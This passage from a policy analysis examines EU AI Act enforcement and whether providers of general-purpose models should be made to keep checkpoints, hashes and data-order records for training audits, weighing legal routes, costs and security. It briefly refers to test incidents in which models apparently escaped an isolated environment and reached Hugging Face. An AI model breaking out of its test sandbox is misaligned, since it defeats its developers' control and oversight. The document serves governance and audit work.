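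Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. When asked, the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 6 December.

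The Commission can use Articles 91 and 92 before it opens proceedings, so opening them wouldn't give it any new access to records. Opening proceedings would be a step towards a possible fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing with supporting evidence. The company might then want its own training records to defend itself.

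### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Both incidents happened during testing, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and some lawyers think it doesn't.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could rely on this argument because Article 55 includes risks from a model's development. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Hugging Face is a real-world setting, but OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in an isolated environment, so it could argue that it never carried out a real-world test.

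The outcome will affect trajectory audits, because training is also development before release. If the exclusion is broad, the Commission can't fine a company merely for how it conducted a training run. It can still ask for records of the run once the model is on the market, because Article 53 requires documentation of the training process and the Commission may need those records to check it.

If a company never releases a model and uses it only for its own research, the company may not count as a provider, and the Commission may have no basis for demanding the model's checkpoints, even if they still exist.

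## Should keeping training records be required, and how could it be?

The Commission can demand only the records that a provider still has, and no rule makes providers of general-purpose models keep checkpoints, training logs or records of data order. The EU could change this in several ways, most of which would let it require better written information fairly quickly. A duty to store large files would probably need either an amendment to the Act or the companies' agreement.

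### Amending Annex XI

The European Commission may amend Annexes XI and XII "in light of evolving technological developments" by delegated act, a binding measure it adopts under a power in the Act (Article 53(6)). Any items it added would apply to every provider that has to write technical documentation, including those that haven't signed the Code.

The European Commission's *Article 97* page sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the act, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either body can block the act within three months, or six if one asks for more time. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

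The Commission could clearly add items such as checkpoint hashes, random seeds or a list of restarts to the Annex, because a provider can write these in a document. It is unsettled whether the Commission could also make providers keep the checkpoints themselves. Article 53(6) doesn't specify what kind of information the Annex may cover, so a broad reading could include weight files.

Four points favour a narrower reading:

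- Article 53 tells providers to "draw up" documentation, and nobody draws up a checkpoint.
- Where legislators wanted companies to keep machine-made records, they wrote the duty into an article, as they did for the logs of high-risk systems. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a paper on records of what AI agents do, notes that data-protection law can override even that article's minimum period.
- A non-EU provider's representative has to hold a copy of everything in Annex XI for ten years. If the Annex included weights, the representative would need a copy of the company's most valuable files.
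- Under the EU treaties, a delegated act can change only the non-essential elements of a law. A costly new storage duty is arguably a political choice for Parliament and the Council.

The narrower reading is more convincing, but no court has decided the question. The Commission could still use the Annex to encourage storage by requiring providers to list every surviving training state, with its step, hash and location. A provider that had deleted everything would then have to disclose that.

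### Other legal routes

Article 53(5) lets the Commission adopt delegated acts on methods of measurement and calculation, mainly for compute and energy. It could require providers to calculate compute from the cluster's usage logs, and perhaps to keep those logs so that others can verify the result. But measuring compute doesn't require checkpoints or the data order, so the Commission can't use these acts to make providers keep them.

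A revised Code could include a commitment to store training records, because companies would agree to it voluntarily. The commitment would fit naturally in the Safety and Security Chapter, since checkpoints can help a company assess risks that stem from development. According to the European Commission, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so a review is due by July 2027. Signatories can decline to sign the new version or leave at any time, though companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information. The Commission can no longer make a code binding on everyone.

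If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may adopt common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55 as a fallback, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* page. These rules would bind all providers. However, the AI Office would first have to reject the Code it has been promoting. The rules could also only implement existing duties, so a storage rule would have to be part of assessing systemic risk or documenting training.

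A harmonised standard could specify technical details, such as which hash method to use and how often to save a training state. But it could only set out how to meet duties already in the Act, and providers could meet them in other ways. Standards also take time to develop. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union says late standards are part of the reason the high-risk rules have been more burdensome than expected.

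Commission guidance is the quickest and weakest option. The Commission could explain that the "other relevant details related to the training" in Annex XI include the run configuration, and it could advise providers to keep the usage logs behind their compute figures, but guidance can't create a duty to keep checkpoints.

The remaining option is to amend the Act. Legislators could add an article that lists the training records providers must keep and sets a retention period. They could also extend the AI Office's new power to order data preservation, which covers AI systems, so that it covers models too. Such orders would come too late for checkpoints that a provider had already deleted.

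### What three levels of duty would allow

The table compares three possible record-keeping duties for the same hypothetical model as before, with 270 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens in a million steps. Each duty after the first includes the records in the row above it.

| Records kept | What an auditor could do | What the auditor still couldn't do | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
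| Hash records and run configuration | Check that a surviving checkpoint or dataset is the original; compare the real settings with the description | Test earlier versions of the model, unless the provider happened to keep them | Megabytes |
| Data order and logs | Find restarts and skipped batches; see which data came just before a jump in the loss; date the crossing of a compute threshold | Test earlier versions; replay a short segment | 100 gigabytes, without the data itself |
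| 100 full training states | Date a behaviour; replay segments; re-run part of the training with different data | Narrow down a change between two saved states without repeating that stretch | 270 terabytes |

Hashes and settings are useful mainly when other records survive. If, after an incident, a provider handed over a checkpoint from step 500,000, the auditor could use its hash to confirm that nobody had altered it since training. Hashes can also help developers. Engineering problems split the training of OPEN-1B into seven segments, and after each restart Donaghy and colleagues compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the original hashes to check that the run had resumed correctly.

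Hashing adds little overhead if the provider does it only when saving a checkpoint. Xia and colleagues found that hashing the training state at every step added at most 0.74% to the step time, though they were training only a small set of added weights. The overhead was much higher for OPEN-1B, where the hash covered the whole model.

A record of the data order is also small. If documents have the same average length as in OPEN-1B's dataset, 1,356 tokens, the example model was trained on about 11 billion of them. A list that identifies each by an eight-byte number takes up about 90 gigabytes. With a data loader like Gensyn's, the seed and the list of data files are enough to reconstruct the order. But the order is of little use if the provider has deleted the documents, so a serious duty to keep records would have to cover the data or a reliable way to retrieve it. For reinforcement learning,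 it would also have to cover the model's attempts and their scores.

An auditor can test what the model could do earlier in training only if the weights from that point were stored. To replay training, the auditor also needs the optimizer's state, which makes up most of a checkpoint, according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026). In Gensyn's number format, it takes eight of the ten bytes per weight. A rule could therefore require storing weights at many points in training and full training states at only a few.

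The interval between saved states also determines how much computation a replay takes. With 100 evenly spaced states, an auditor who replays one interval repeats 1% of the run, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations, which is more than twice the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for auditing fine-tuning with the same trade-off, in which the trainer saves fewer states and someone recomputes the missing ones during the audit.

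A rule could require providers to keep the checkpoint from the end of each training stage and every checkpoint they test under the Code, which may be better than keeping evenly spaced ones. Each reported score would then correspond to a saved model, and an auditor could repeat the test.

### Existing proposals

Few published proposals would make developers keep checkpoints or training logs, and the closest ones have other purposes. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is about verifying compliance with rules on large training runs, including between countries. In his scheme, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises it, firmware on the chips would periodically save snapshots of the weights and hash them, and inspectors would then examine the logs of a sample of chips. According to that review, such methods still need research and development. *Verifying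 International Agreements on AI* (2025) names only a handful of specific verification proposals, including Shavit's.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes giving a company's own auditors snapshots of the weights from defined points in development, version histories of the training code and settings, and logs of what the data filters removed.

The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues proposed in January 2026 corresponds roughly to hash records and run configuration, with some logs and a record of who approved what. For pre-training, they want developers to record at least the source and licence of each part of the data, the filtering steps, the dataset versions, and enough of the configuration to reproduce the run. Each ledger entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an entry later breaks the chain.

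Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small program that adds entries during fine-tuning, including one whenever the training software saves a checkpoint. The entry shows that the checkpoint existed but doesn't preserve it. They leave open how long developers should keep the data and who should control access to it.

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that commented on three drafts of the Code, criticises how the Code treats data. It argues that the form's open text boxes let companies give sparse answers and appear transparent without becoming more accountable. It wants the documentation to be public and machine-readable, with specific criteria for each description, permanent identifiers for datasets, and the names of the organisations that curated and labelled them.

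The ODI asks for better documentation rather than stored training runs. Its identifiers would still help a trajectory auditor find the exact version of a dataset that a data-order record refers to.

### Who would hold the records, and for how long

The simplest arrangement is for the provider to keep the large files and an outsider to keep the hashes. Without an outsider, a developer could rewrite the whole chain of hashes from the beginning. Ojewale and colleagues suggest anchoring the ledger with an external timestamping service or having a neutral party run it. The AI Office could store a run's final hash in a few bytes without learning anything about the model.

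The provider has to lodge the hashes during training, but the Act mostly doesn't apply until a model reaches the market. A rule could require the documentation due at release to include hashes lodged during training, so a provider planning to sell in the EU would have to prepare in advance. For models with systemic risk, the provider could start lodging hashes when it notifies the Commission that the model will cross the compute threshold.

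Giving the AI Office copies of the checkpoints would stop a provider from destroying the only copies, but it would also give thieves a second target. Encrypted storage with a key split between the provider and an independent body would be safer, since neither could open the files alone. The provider would still need its own copy for research.

How long a record must be kept could depend on its size. Hashes, settings and data order are small enough to keep for ten years, like the written documentation. A shorter period, or deleting some of the states over time, makes more sense for full training states. Nguyen and colleagues reduced peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by letting the trainer delete unneeded states after each pass through the data. A regulator could let providers delete some states after release but require them to keep the rest while the model is on sale.

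### The case for a duty

Recreating a lost training state costs far more than keeping it. Suppose storage costs $10 per terabyte per month and a chip costs $2 per hour. One full state of the example model takes up 2.7 terabytes, so storing it for ten years would cost about $3,200. If the run took 700,000 chip-days, recreating a state from the halfway point would cost about $17 million, and would work only if the other records had survived. Nobody will ever look at most stored states, but a provider can't know in advance which ones an investigator will need.

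The cause of an incident may lie in the model's training. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that after a serious incident, the parties must be able to reconstruct what happened and identify the state the system was in. The paper concentrates on operating logs, but the same reasoning applies to training when investigators need to know why a model was inclined to do harm. The best objection is that many incidents have causes outside training, such as a badly configured tool, and that developers can often fix a model without knowing its history. Ojewale and colleagues also caution that an audit trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another.

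Companies don't necessarily keep the training records that would be useful to them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends a setting that keeps only the two most recent checkpoints. Yet 22 of its findings came from re-examining old checkpoints and logs, without any new training.

### Objections

The EU has been moving towards lighter documentation requirements. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, the Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" when it published the Code. Companies had complained that EU digital rules were too burdensome, and the ODI notes that Meta refused to sign the Code over concerns it would stifle innovation. The Omnibus then simplified documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.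 A storage duty limited to models with systemic risk would be compatible with that relief, because it would fall on a few, mostly large companies.

Providers could afford a duty to keep a modest number of training states, but not all of them. At the prices above, keeping 100 full states of the example model for ten years would cost about $320,000, or 1% of the $34 million spent on chips for the run. Keeping 10,000 would cost about as much as the run itself. Saving the states would add little work, because developers already save them to recover from crashes. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 chips, saving took less than 0.6% of the training time.

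Storing more weights gives attackers more to steal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it could take many years to secure weights against the most capable states, and suggests confining them to a few locations. Providers can reply that they must protect the finished model anyway, and that old checkpoints can stay encrypted and offline. This reply works better for early checkpoints, which are less capable, than for those saved just before safety training, which may have most of the final model's skills but refuse few of the requests it would refuse.

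The configuration and data order would show a competitor much of how a company trains its models. But a company can be required to keep records without being required to disclose them, and hashes reveal almost nothing. Anyone who obtains documentation under Article 53 must also keep it confidential. Companies can fairly object that once records exist, the Commission can ask for them.

Data protection and copyright pose a harder problem. EU law limits how long companies may keep personal data, so *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) advises keeping only necessary records. The copyright exception for text and data mining lets companies keep copies only as long as that purpose requires, which may not include audits. Legislators could create a clear legal basis for restricted storage, but the Commission couldn't override copyright law by amending an annex. A provider could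 delete a disputed document and keep its hash and position. An auditor would then see that something was missing but couldn't exactly replay the training step that used it.

Nobody has shown that replay works on the largest training runs. OPEN-1B was far smaller, and making it exactly reproducible slowed its training considerably. This is a strong reason not to require exactly reproducible training, but a weaker reason to let providers delete everything, because an auditor can test an old checkpoint without replaying anything, and researchers can't develop methods for frontier runs if no records of them survive. Choi and colleagues recommend keeping verification schemes simple, flexible and cheap. A duty to keep the checkpoints that a provider has already tested would meet that standard, and auditors could apply existing methods to them.
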